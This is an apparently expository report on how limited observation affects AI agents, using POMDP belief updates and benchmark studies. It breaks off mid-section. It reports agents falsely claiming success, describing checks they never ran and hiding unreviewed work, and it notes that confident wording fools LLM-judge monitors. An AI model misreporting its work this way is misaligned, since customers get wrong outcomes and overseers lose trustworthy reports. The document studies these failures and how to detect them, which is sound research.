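# How limited observation affects AI agents' error correction and confidence in their own success

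## What an agent can and cannot observe

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, works on a task by acting on something outside itself, for example by editing files, changing database records, clicking through a website or moving a robot arm. After each action, the agent receives a report of the result, such as a tool message, a log, a screenshot or a camera frame. These reports can be late, incomplete or wrong. An agent that relies on them may miss a mistake it could have fixed, and may tell its user that the work is done when it is not.

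Researchers in planning and control call this condition partial observability, and they worked out its mathematics decades before language models were connected to tools. The mathematics provides a way to calculate how confident an agent should be after a given set of observations, and to separate the mistakes a more careful agent would have avoided from those no agent could have avoided with the same tools.

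### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, Bolin's term for the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a particular command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

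The model's final message, "I added the architecture.md you asked for" in Bolin's example, signals the end of the turn. The loop Bolin describes does not compare this message with the file system before returning control to the user, so the work is unchecked at that point unless the model has checked it.

When a customer asks a customer-service agent for a refund, the model calls a refund tool with the order number, the harness passes the call to the payment system, and the reply is "OK". The database may now contain a refund record, or it may be unchanged, for instance because the tool replies "OK" as soon as it queues a request and the queue then drops it. The model sees the same "OK" in both cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database has no record of one.

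### State, observation and belief

The environment state is what is true in the database, file system, application or room the agent acts on. An observation is what the agent receives about that state. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns, or should assign, to the possible environment states given what it has observed. In the refund case, the state is whether the record exists, the observation is "OK", and the belief is a probability such as 0.87.

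A tool result may be the best evidence an agent has, but it is still an observation of the environment's state, and the ground truth is the state itself, such as the row in a database. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic, for example, advises that agents should gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and names tool call results as an example. The state can be far larger than what the agent observes. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a company's digital workspace may include millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs, while an agent that has just edited a customer record gets back the updated record, a success message or an error.

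The standard formal model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into AI. It consists of sets of states, actions and possible observations, a reward for being in the right state or taking the right action, and two probability functions. The transition function T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation function O(o|s′,a) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

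Recent work on language-model agents uses the same model. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) adds that an agent can see neither the state nor the reward while it is running, so it has to infer whether the task has succeeded.

It makes the inference by updating its belief. Write b(s) for the probability the agent gave to state s before acting, and b′(s′) for the probability it should give to state s′ after taking action a and receiving observation o. Then

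b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) × Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how likely the environment is to be in s′ now, by adding up the chances of getting there from every state s it might have been in. The factor O weights this prediction by how well s′ accounts for the observation that came back. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after computing the right-hand side for every s′, one divides each result by their total to make the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied once per step. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a belief computed this way contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state, and that it matches the true probabilities of the states if T and O are correct.

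### The refund by Bayes' rule

An "OK" reply can be weak evidence that a tool call worked, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose an agent knows that an order has not been refunded and makes a refund call that works 80 percent of the time. Its prediction step then gives 0.80 to "refunded" and 0.20 to "not refunded". Suppose the tool replies "OK" with probability 0.98 when the refund has worked and 0.60 when it has failed silently, with a normal-looking reply and no error message.

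The weight for "refunded" is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, and for "not refunded" it is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120. Dividing 0.784 by the total of 0.904 gives about 0.87. The reply has raised the agent's confidence that the refund went through from 0.80 to 0.87. If the agent tells customers at this point that their refund has gone through, it will be wrong for roughly one in eight of them.

The agent could now do a read-back, a separate read of the environment state to check whether the action took effect. Suppose a lookup finds the refund record with probability 0.95 if the refund worked and 0.02 if it did not. Reading doesn't change the database, so the prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and only the weighing step can change it.

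| Observation | Chance if the refund worked | Chance if it silently failed | Belief that it worked, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK" from the refund tool | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Then a read-back that finds the record | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| Or a read-back that finds no record | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The strength of each observation as evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. "OK" is only about 1.6 times as likely after a success as after a silent failure, whereas a found record is 47.5 times as likely. An empty lookup, shown in the last row, is strong evidence of failure, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the refund exists and the lookup missed it. An agent that responds by issuing the refund again will therefore sometimes pay the customer twice.

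These results depend on the agent having the right figures for O. Suppose an agent assumes that silent failures produce "OK" only 5 percent of the time, when the real figure is 60 percent. After seeing "OK", it calculates a 0.99 probability of success, but the true frequency is 0.87. Much overconfidence could arise this way, with the agent reasoning correctly from a mistaken assumption about how reliably a normal-looking reply indicates success.

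Language-model agents do not usually perform this calculation. *PABU* (2026) notes that the environment's dynamics and the ideal way to form a belief are unknown in practice, and that standard agents act directly on the full text of their history. Some designs, such as the *Belief-State Engine* (2026), do keep an explicit belief outside the model. The update rule is best treated as a standard for judging an agent's stated confidence, not as a description of the agent's internal process.

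The same theory covers the decision whether to check. In a POMDP, any action may change the state, yield information or do both, so there is no separate category of sensing actions. The agent weighs these effects against the action's penalty. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. An agent with no information loses 45 on average by opening a door, so it should listen first. Over the long run, its best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, when the probability that the tiger is on that side is about 0.97. If listening is only 65 percent reliable, the agent needs a lead of five.

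A read-back gives the refund agent evidence about the true state, as listening does in the tiger problem. But each listen in the tiger problem provides independent evidence, whereas two lookups in the same out-of-date copy of a database will tend to return the same wrong answer. An agent that counts those lookups as two independent observations will become too confident.

### States that no policy can tell apart

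An agent cannot distinguish between two environment states, s₁ and s₂, if, for every sequence of actions available to it, every sequence of observations has the same probability starting from s₁ as from s₂. This is true whatever policy the agent follows, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.

At the start, the agent's history is the same in both cases, so the policy chooses each possible first action with the same probability. By assumption, the observation that follows also has the same probabilities in both cases, so the history after one step does too. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The agent's closing message is also an action chosen from the history, so if the agent announces success with probability 0.9 in s₁, where the refund exists, it does so with probability 0.9 in s₂, where the refund does not exist. This also holds for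 a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning, since both work from the same history.

The condition covers whole sequences of actions, so it is much stronger than requiring two states to look alike at one moment. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three identical squares. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square has risen from one third to 0.736. The robot can work this out from its memory of what it did and saw and its knowledge of how moves work, even though the fourth square looks the same as the first two.

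Suppose the refund agent has no lookup tool and its refund tool returns "OK" equally often after successes and silent failures. An "OK" then multiplies both weights in Bayes' rule by the same number, so the agent's belief stays at 0.80 however long it deliberates.

An agent's confidence is usually expected to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. Of all the runs in which a calibrated agent states 0.80, about 80 percent should succeed. An agent that states 0.80 for every one of these refunds is perfectly calibrated, since one in five failed, but its estimates don't help identify which one.

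A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With successful refunds as the positive cases, the agent that always answers 0.80 has an AUROC of 0.5. An agent that states 0.99 after every success and 0.98 after every failure has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated, because it is almost certain of tasks that failed. If success and failure look identical to an agent, its confidence can still be calibrated, but it cannot rank successes above failures better than chance. An honest agent would then tell the customer that the request has gone in and that it cannot confirm the outcome.

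### How observation becomes narrow

In the extreme case, different states produce identical observations. More often, the observation function is narrow, and different states produce observations that are only similar. This narrowing can happen at several points between the environment and the model.

The refund tool's "OK" shows that some system received a request, but little about what the system did next. Real payment systems usually provide more detail on request. *Refund and cancel payments*, developer documentation from the payment company Stripe, describes a refund as an object with a status such as pending, succeeded or failed, which software can retrieve at any time. For example, a card refund stays pending while the merchant's balance is too low to cover it. A tool that returns only "OK" omits the status, which the agent needs to tell whether the refund succeeded.

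Truncation and filtering remove content from an observation before it reaches the model. A harness that passes on only the first few hundred lines of a long log will omit an error on the last line. Cutting is useful because every token costs money and takes up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a large table from which the model needs a single column, and recommends letting the model write code to select what it reads. The model then makes the choice instead of a fixed filter, but it has little reason to select rows that would reveal a problem it does not suspect. Observations can also disappear after the model has read them. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces its history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it, a step that Bolin calls compaction, and a warning from an early tool call may be lost.

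An observation can also be stale, meaning that it was correct earlier but no longer is. A refund, for example, can fail after an agent has checked it. A bank that cannot process a refund returns the money, which according to Stripe can take up to 30 days. An agent may retrieve the refund a minute after issuing it and see no problem, only for the refund to fail three weeks later, even though the agent made no mistake. The customer cannot quickly correct the agent either, because the credit takes roughly 5 to 10 business days to appear.

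Low-resolution images can hide details an agent needs. After a screenshot has been scaled down, a ticked and an unticked box may differ by only a few pixels, and a lid resting on a jar can look the same to a camera as a lid screwed tight. Even a sharp image may show only part of the scene. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, cites web agents that see only the focused tab or a limited portion of the page, and robots in simulated rooms that see only what is in front of their camera. Such agents have to work out the rest from their history, or scroll, switch tabs or turn round to see it.

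### Unavailable, unsought and unused evidence

When an agent fails a task, Advani distinguishes false success, where the agent claims completion although the environment state shows otherwise, from honest failure, where it acknowledges that it could not complete the task, for instance by handing the customer over to a human. Hallucinated verification is when an agent reports a check that it never ran or whose result it invented, such as "I have confirmed the refund in our system" after a run with no lookup. This can happen even when the task succeeded, but it does extra damage when the task failed because it removes the listener's reason to check for themselves.

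These terms classify what the agent said but don't explain why it was wrong. The following sections therefore group cases by what happened to the evidence of failure. This grouping was devised for this report and is not an established classification.

- The evidence was *unavailable* if no check open to the agent could have revealed the failure. The refund agent with no lookup tool and an uninformative "OK" is in this position, and so is the agent whose refund bounces three weeks after the conversation ends.
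- It was *unsought* if a check was possible and the agent did not make it. Here the agent has a lookup tool, receives "OK", and closes the conversation at a belief of 0.87 when one more call would have taken it to 0.997 or 0.25.
- It was *unused* if the evidence was already in view. Suppose that the reply had been "OK, amount refunded: 0.00" and the agent still announced a refund of $686.

The first step in classifying a case is to check whether the agent's history contains an observation that pointed to failure. If it does, the agent had evidence it didn't use, regardless of what other checks it could have run. If it doesn't, the next step is to determine whether any available action would have produced different observations after a failure than after a success. This requires a record of the run and a list of the agent's tools. A success rate alone is not enough, so some published results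 can be classified only tentatively.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If a log was cut off before an error message, that message is unsought evidence if the agent could have requested the rest of the log, and unavailable if it could not. Evidence that the agent once saw but that compaction has deleted counts here as unsought, because by the time of the closing message the agent would have to find it again. An agent that leaves evidence unsought by skipping a laborious check on a trivial task may be acting sensibly, as long as it does not then write as though it had checked.

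Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different fixes. When evidence is unavailable, only a change to the environment or the tools can help, such as a lookup function or a more informative reply. When the agent could have looked for evidence but didn't, either the agent needs to check more readily or the harness needs to run the check itself before it accepts a closing message. When the agent saw the evidence but didn't use it, another tool may help very little, since the agent has already reported success despite a clear sign of failure.

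## Service agents that report changes the database does not contain

Customer service is a convenient setting for studying false success because researchers can check the company's database to confirm whether a refund or new booking exists. Advani compared agents' closing claims with the final state of the environment in the benchmarks tau2-bench and AppWorld.

### How the study labelled claims

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline, an online shop or a phone company. The agent follows a written policy and uses tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database or, in the phone company tasks, the customer's phone is in the state the task requires. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2,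 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

The check shows that a run failed, but not what the agent said about it. Advani therefore used regular expressions (text patterns) to search the closing message of each failed run. One set matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "refund of $", and the other matched admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a run as a false success if its message matched only the first set (616 runs) and as an honest failure if it matched only the second (753). Advani called the remaining 361 ambiguous because their messages matched both sets or neither.

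A human reader agreed with these labels on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 runs. The sample contained no ambiguous runs, so it does not show how many false claims the patterns missed. For example, "I am sorry for the delay. Your refund has been processed" matches both sets of patterns and would count as ambiguous even if no refund existed. If every ambiguous run were a false success, false successes would rise from 36 to 56 percent of all failures.

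The count of false successes can also err in the other direction, by including reports that are literally true. If an agent moves a customer to the wrong flight and says that the reservation has been updated, the statement is true, but the run fails the check and counts as a false success. Such cases may be common. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent on the original tau-bench's airline tasks and 96 percent on its retail tasks.

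AppWorld agents operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, so no one has to interpret text to know what they reported. Two of the four agent designs in the published runs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from before 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of agents.

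### How common false success was

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench retail | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, status given | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | none |

These figures are shares of failed runs, and most tau2-bench runs succeeded. False successes made up about 6 percent of all runs. For a customer who has just been told that the job is done, the relevant figure is the share of such claims that are false. That share was 7 percent if every successful run ended with a claim of completion, and higher if some did not.

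The AppWorld figure looks much worse than the others partly because it leaves out runs that stopped without writing any status. The two designs that Advani kept had 1,042 such runs, which Advani describes as stopping mid-task. Counting them as failures lowers the false-success share from 76 to 49 percent, close to the airline and retail figures.

On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35 percent for the two Claude models and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the Qwen model's false successes, Advani found reasoning that explained why the action should have worked, without checking that it had. This may explain the Qwen model's high share, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes false success more likely in general. The ranking also depends on which domains each model failed in, since a model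 that failed mostly in telecom would have a low share for that reason alone.

### Why telecom may be different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent has tools, so the customer knows only what the agent says. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools for reading its condition and 15 for changing it.

Barres and colleagues give an example in which a customer has no service because the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is badly seated. The agent suggests turning airplane mode off. The customer does so and reports that there is still no signal. The agent then suggests reseating the SIM card, and the conversation ends once the status bar shows full signal. If the agent had announced success after the first step, the customer's next message would have corrected it without the agent having to check.

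Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The rate in telecom is clearly low, at 15 false successes among 442 failures, but one domain is not enough to tell which of its features made it low. Telecom also has different tasks and a different grading method. Its simulated customer ends the conversation when the problem is solved or when the customer is transferred to a human, so a failed conversation is likely to end in a transfer, which the patterns count as honest failure.

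The simulated customers also make fewer mistakes in telecom. Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer model in 16 percent of telecom conversations, compared with 40 percent in retail and 47 percent in airline. Most of these errors did not prevent the agent from solving the task, but some did. If the customer model omits a requirement, the agent can do everything the customer asked, report it truthfully and still fail the check.

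A better test would keep the tasks the same and change only who can see the phone. Barres and colleagues have already built a version of telecom with no customer, in which the agent operates the phone's tools itself, and it provides most of what this test needs. Comparing false-success rates between the two versions would help separate the effect of the customer's reports from that of the tasks.

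### Reading without writing

Each AppWorld run is a sequence of calls that either read data or change it. Among the failed runs, the best predictors of an agent reporting "success" were repeated reads, such as listing payment transactions or liked songs, followed directly by the completion message. Repeated attempts to change something, such as placing an Amazon order two or three times, predicted that the agent would admit failure.

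On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure, averaging 51 compared with 34. Advani interprets this to mean that agents explored very little before falsely claiming success on the easiest tasks, but explored at length before doing so on the hardest.

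An agent that should have sent a payment but only read the list of past payments doesn't need to check the database again to find its mistake. Its own history shows that it never made a payment call, but it doesn't use this evidence. It is unclear how many runs fit this description, because the predictors are statistical tendencies, not a count of runs without a write. Some tasks also require no write. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) found that 37 of AppWorld's 244 scenarios only read data.

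### Why language models judged the runs poorly

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model, called an LLM judge, read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five prompts on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result at separating false successes from real ones, an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing), when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58.

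More information about the task did not help the judges much. Advani gave three of them the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never had. In principle, a judge could compare that list with the calls in the record. With the specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.53.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that admitted failure. Removing the closing message helped, which supports this explanation, but the improvement was small, so the wording is probably only part of the problem. Missing evidence may also have contributed. Advani's classifiers received runs with each tool result cut off after 300 characters, and the judges may have received the same version.

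The judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, is less informative than it seems because the test set contained no successful runs, only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" all 200 times and score about 0.5.

A later experiment suggests that the instructions matter a lot. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a small simulated support desk, copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33 percent of the correct runs. When the same model was given the full record and told to check each step, it found all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

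But the judge found only 9 of 50 promises that Mohammadi had added to the final reply without any support in the record. It could check the steps against a written procedure and still miss an unsupported claim in the reply, the error that matters for false success. Advani's step-by-step prompt also gained little on tau2-bench, where the runs are less uniform than Mohammadi's scripted ones. Both studies tested judges that read a record, and a judge that can inspect the screen or the live system has other evidence.

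### What simple classifiers detect

Advani's alternative was a classifier with no built-in knowledge of the task. It represents each run by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare across runs, and learns from labelled examples which of them are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes roughly a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. On AppWorld, a version that uses the sequence of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95.

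The classifier doesn't check the database either. Its advantage is that it was trained on labelled failures, so it can learn which kinds of conversation tend to end in a false claim. Some of what it learns may be as crude as the conversation's topic. Telecom accounts for 44 percent of the successful tau2-bench runs but only 2 percent of the false successes, so a detector that identified only whether a conversation was about telecom would score about 0.71 on the full set of runs.

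The results on new domains fit this concern. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the score of the simplest classifier, a logistic regression, to 0.83 but lowered that of a more flexible one, based on decision trees, to 0.54. A company could use logistic regression in a new setting, but it would first have to find and label a few hundred of its own runs.

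The AppWorld score of 0.95 appears to measure how well the classifier separates failures that the agent denied from failures that it admitted. Advani's tests on the four models total 1,879 runs, exactly the number of false successes and honest failures combined. This is an easier task than the one a company needs done, because the status field already shows whether the agent admitted failure. A company needs to separate false claims of success from true ones, and the 0.95 does not show how well the classifier would do that.

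### The cost of reviewing flagged runs

Advani proposes using the tau2-bench classifier to choose which runs a person should review. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 runs, of which 700 are false successes and 9,300 are real successes, the same proportion as in Advani's data.

| Share of runs flagged | Runs to review | False successes found | False successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
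| 5% | 500 | about 360 | 340 | 140 |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 500 | 200 | 500 |
| 20% | 2,000 | about 620 | 80 | 1,380 |

Flagging 10 percent of the runs, or 1,000, catches 72 percent of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs are false alarms. Reviewing 1,000 runs at random would find about 70 false successes. Flagging another 1,000 catches only about 120 more. Whether the extra reviews are worth doing depends on how much harm a missed case does, which is greater for an unpaid refund than for an unsent newsletter.

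Advani reports that the best judge catches 13 percent of false successes at the same flag rate. The comparison is unequal because the judge's figures imply that about 45 percent of the runs in its test set were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the runs could catch at most 22 percent of them. If the judge's test set had the same proportion of false successes as the classifier's, the judge would catch roughly 16 percent, still far less than the classifier.

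The 72 percent figure is probably optimistic for new kinds of request. The three rows of the table together imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the 0.94 the classifier scored when the same tasks appeared in training and testing than to the 0.83 it scored on unfamiliar tasks.

Wording can also mislead these detectors. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 honest closing messages as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. The classifier changed its verdict on 20 percent of them and the judges on 24 percent. Advani counts every change as an error. That seems right for the judges, since the tasks' outcomes had not changed. But the rewritten runs are false successes by the study's own definition, so a good classifier should have flagged all 50. On that reading, it missed 40, an error rate of 80 percent rather than 20.

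### Whether a read-back would have helped

Barres and colleagues list six read tools for the agent in tau2-bench's airline domain, six in retail and seven in telecom, so the agent could have checked the database in all 1,730 failed runs. Advani's labels do not record what went wrong in each run, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a check would have exposed the failure.

If the agent never made the change, or its call returned an error, the evidence was already in its history and a lookup would only have repeated it. The clearest case of evidence the agent did not look for is when it changed one booking and forgot a second, because it could have found the omission by comparing the customer's request with a fresh lookup.

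Reading a record back is much less useful when the agent has misread the request or the policy. An agent that has booked the wrong flight looks up the reservation, finds the flight it meant to book and becomes more confident. The evidence of its mistake is in the customer's message or the policy document, which it has already read. If the simulated customer left out a requirement, no lookup in the company's database would reveal it, but asking the customer might.

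Tau2-bench does not include silent tool faults by design, such as a refund tool that replies "OK" and does nothing, so they are unlikely to explain many of these cases. The agents could probably have avoided most of the false successes there with the information and tools they had. Sorting the 616 runs into missing, failed, incomplete and wrong changes would show how many needed another lookup and how many needed a more careful reading of the information already available.

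### Results from newer models

Lia and Dipta's study is the closest thing to a replication on current models. They ran 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on AppWorld tasks. A program flagged each run in which the agent reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action it had never taken. It flagged 27.4 percent of ordinary runs, and 61.4 percent after the researchers added four hazards, including conflicting instructions from other people and writes that failed and left it unclear whether they had taken effect.

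Newer models succeed more often, so they have fewer chances to falsely claim success, but these figures provide little evidence that they are more likely to report their failures. The average pass rate was 69.5 percent without the hazards and 31.3 percent with them. If every flagged run failed, agents overclaimed in about nine out of ten failures in both conditions. The true share is lower because a run can pass the task's check and still be flagged. The similar ratios suggest that the hazards increased overclaiming mainly by making agents fail more often.

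Two other papers also found false claims by current agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted between 17 and 55 confirmed false completion claims for each of five models. Some of these claims came from runs that passed in full, which Advani's method excludes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that when agents had not opened every file they were asked to review, they hid or denied this in 80 percent of their reports.

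Training may contribute to these false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which a tool rejected the agent's attempt to deliver audio clips. The agent acknowledged the failure in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. Both runs received full reward because the grader checked only the final state, and such a reward does not discourage false claims. This is a single case, and it does not show that the models in Advani's study learned to make false reports this way.

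When the failure is obvious, newer models can report it well. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example a test program that had crashed. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8 percent of replies claimed a success that the evidence did not support. The three models tested first, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, made these claims mostly when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers or asked them to conceal the failure, and almost never under neutral prompts. This suggests that the much higher rates on AppWorld come more from failing to notice, over a long series of calls, that something is missing than from ignoring a plain error message.

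An instruction not to make unsupported claims reduced the rate of false claims of success across the six models to 9.3 percent. Requiring replies to have separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8 percent, and human raters judged more of the replies useful. But all 100 tasks involved a failed tool, so the experiment could not show whether the stricter format also makes agents doubt work they have completed.

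## Tool results that are wrong but look normal

Zhu and colleagues tested six models on tool failures that were visible to the models, but many failures give no visible sign. An explicit fault comes with an error message, such as a timeout or a denied permission. A silent fault returns a normal-looking but wrong result, such as a price that is 40 percent too high or a list with half its rows missing.

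Several research groups have deliberately added both kinds of fault to agents' tools. Because they know what they changed, they can measure separately whether an agent notices a fault, whether it reacts, and whether it still gets the right answer.

### Silent faults in existing tools

Silent faults also occur without researchers introducing them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited part of ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. Information can disappear at each step as a request passes from the agent to a wrapper (a small program that presents the database as a tool), then to the database's API (its interface for other software), and then to the database.

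The structural biology database EMDB holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, supplies quality scores for each genome through its API, but the wrapper discards them. Expression Atlas returns gene expression values without their unit. In all three cases the call succeeds, and the reply contains no sign that anything is missing.

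Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 databases. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. In a few cases the agent received the information and misread it. One agent interpreted a score of 500 in the ChIP-Atlas database as a raw count, although the documentation defines the score as a logarithmic measure of statistical significance.

The researchers had a language model search documentation and bug reports for likely faults and then tested for those, so their sample is biased towards faults and the ratio of 91 to 198 does not estimate how often such tools fail. The audit is more informative about the kind of fault. Most of the faults it describes are permanent, so an agent that repeats its search gets the same capped list or the same missing field. If the agent has no other route to the database, it cannot get the evidence. Most of the experiments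 below are easier for the agent, because a second call usually returns the correct result.

### From a broken calculator to agents at work

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with a single tool and a single step. Five models received arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output, which had been altered by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. Their accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below their accuracy without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

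The models did better when Sun and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject the output. GPT-4 judged 92 percent of outputs correctly, and the larger models often rejected wrong answers to problems they could not solve themselves. But an agent in the middle of a task isn't asked to judge the output, so it has to suspect an error without being prompted.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents under those conditions. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar services. Each task takes several turns of conversation. Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools that could inject one of four faults:

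- a timeout error
- a tool that is suddenly unavailable
- an error saying that a parameter name is unknown, as if the tool's developers had renamed it
- a corrupted value, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing

The first three are explicit faults and the fourth is silent. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the run (the median was the agent's third step), and later calls worked normally. The corruption changed only what the agent saw, and the environment was in the same state as after a successful call. An agent that repeated a corrupted read would therefore have received the true value.

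Kraishan tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-following model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. There were 1,920 trials, including runs with no fault. Kraishan excluded 226 in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

To measure whether agents noticed faulty results, Kraishan had a language model read the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, and decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its decisions matched a human reader's on 86 percent of 92 sampled trials.

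| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to 91.3 percent of explicit faults and 58.8 percent of silent ones. They reacted to the three kinds of explicit fault at rates within half a point of each other, even though those faults call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to spot a corrupted value it has to compare that value with something else, for example by noticing that a car's fuel level exceeds the size of its tank.

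The 58.8 percent figure overstates how well agents detect silent faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of the trials where the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of the corrupted trials anyway, the corruption itself prompted a report in only about 44 percent of the rest. Using agents' remarks to detect faults gives an AUROC of 0.66 for silent faults, compared with 0.82 for explicit ones.

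### Why a missed fault can look harmless

In the last column of the table, failing to notice a corrupted value seems to have almost no effect on recovery. Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final environment state with that of a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Because agents vary from run to run, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, and the 60.4 percent for corrupted values is within that variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

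This measure leaves out what the agent told the user. An agent that repeats a wrong share price it has read leaves the environment in the correct state but misinforms the user. This omission also makes it hard to tell whether noticing a fault helps. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7 percent when they did not. Noticing was associated with better recovery after Kraishan controlled for the type of fault, but the association weakened after also controlling for differences between models.

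Grading the answer gives different results. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs of e-commerce workflows, stopped each at a chosen point, and had ten recent models continue from there. At 167 such points, they gave the model either the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure, and kept everything before it identical. They wrote each user request so that the right answer depended on that value.

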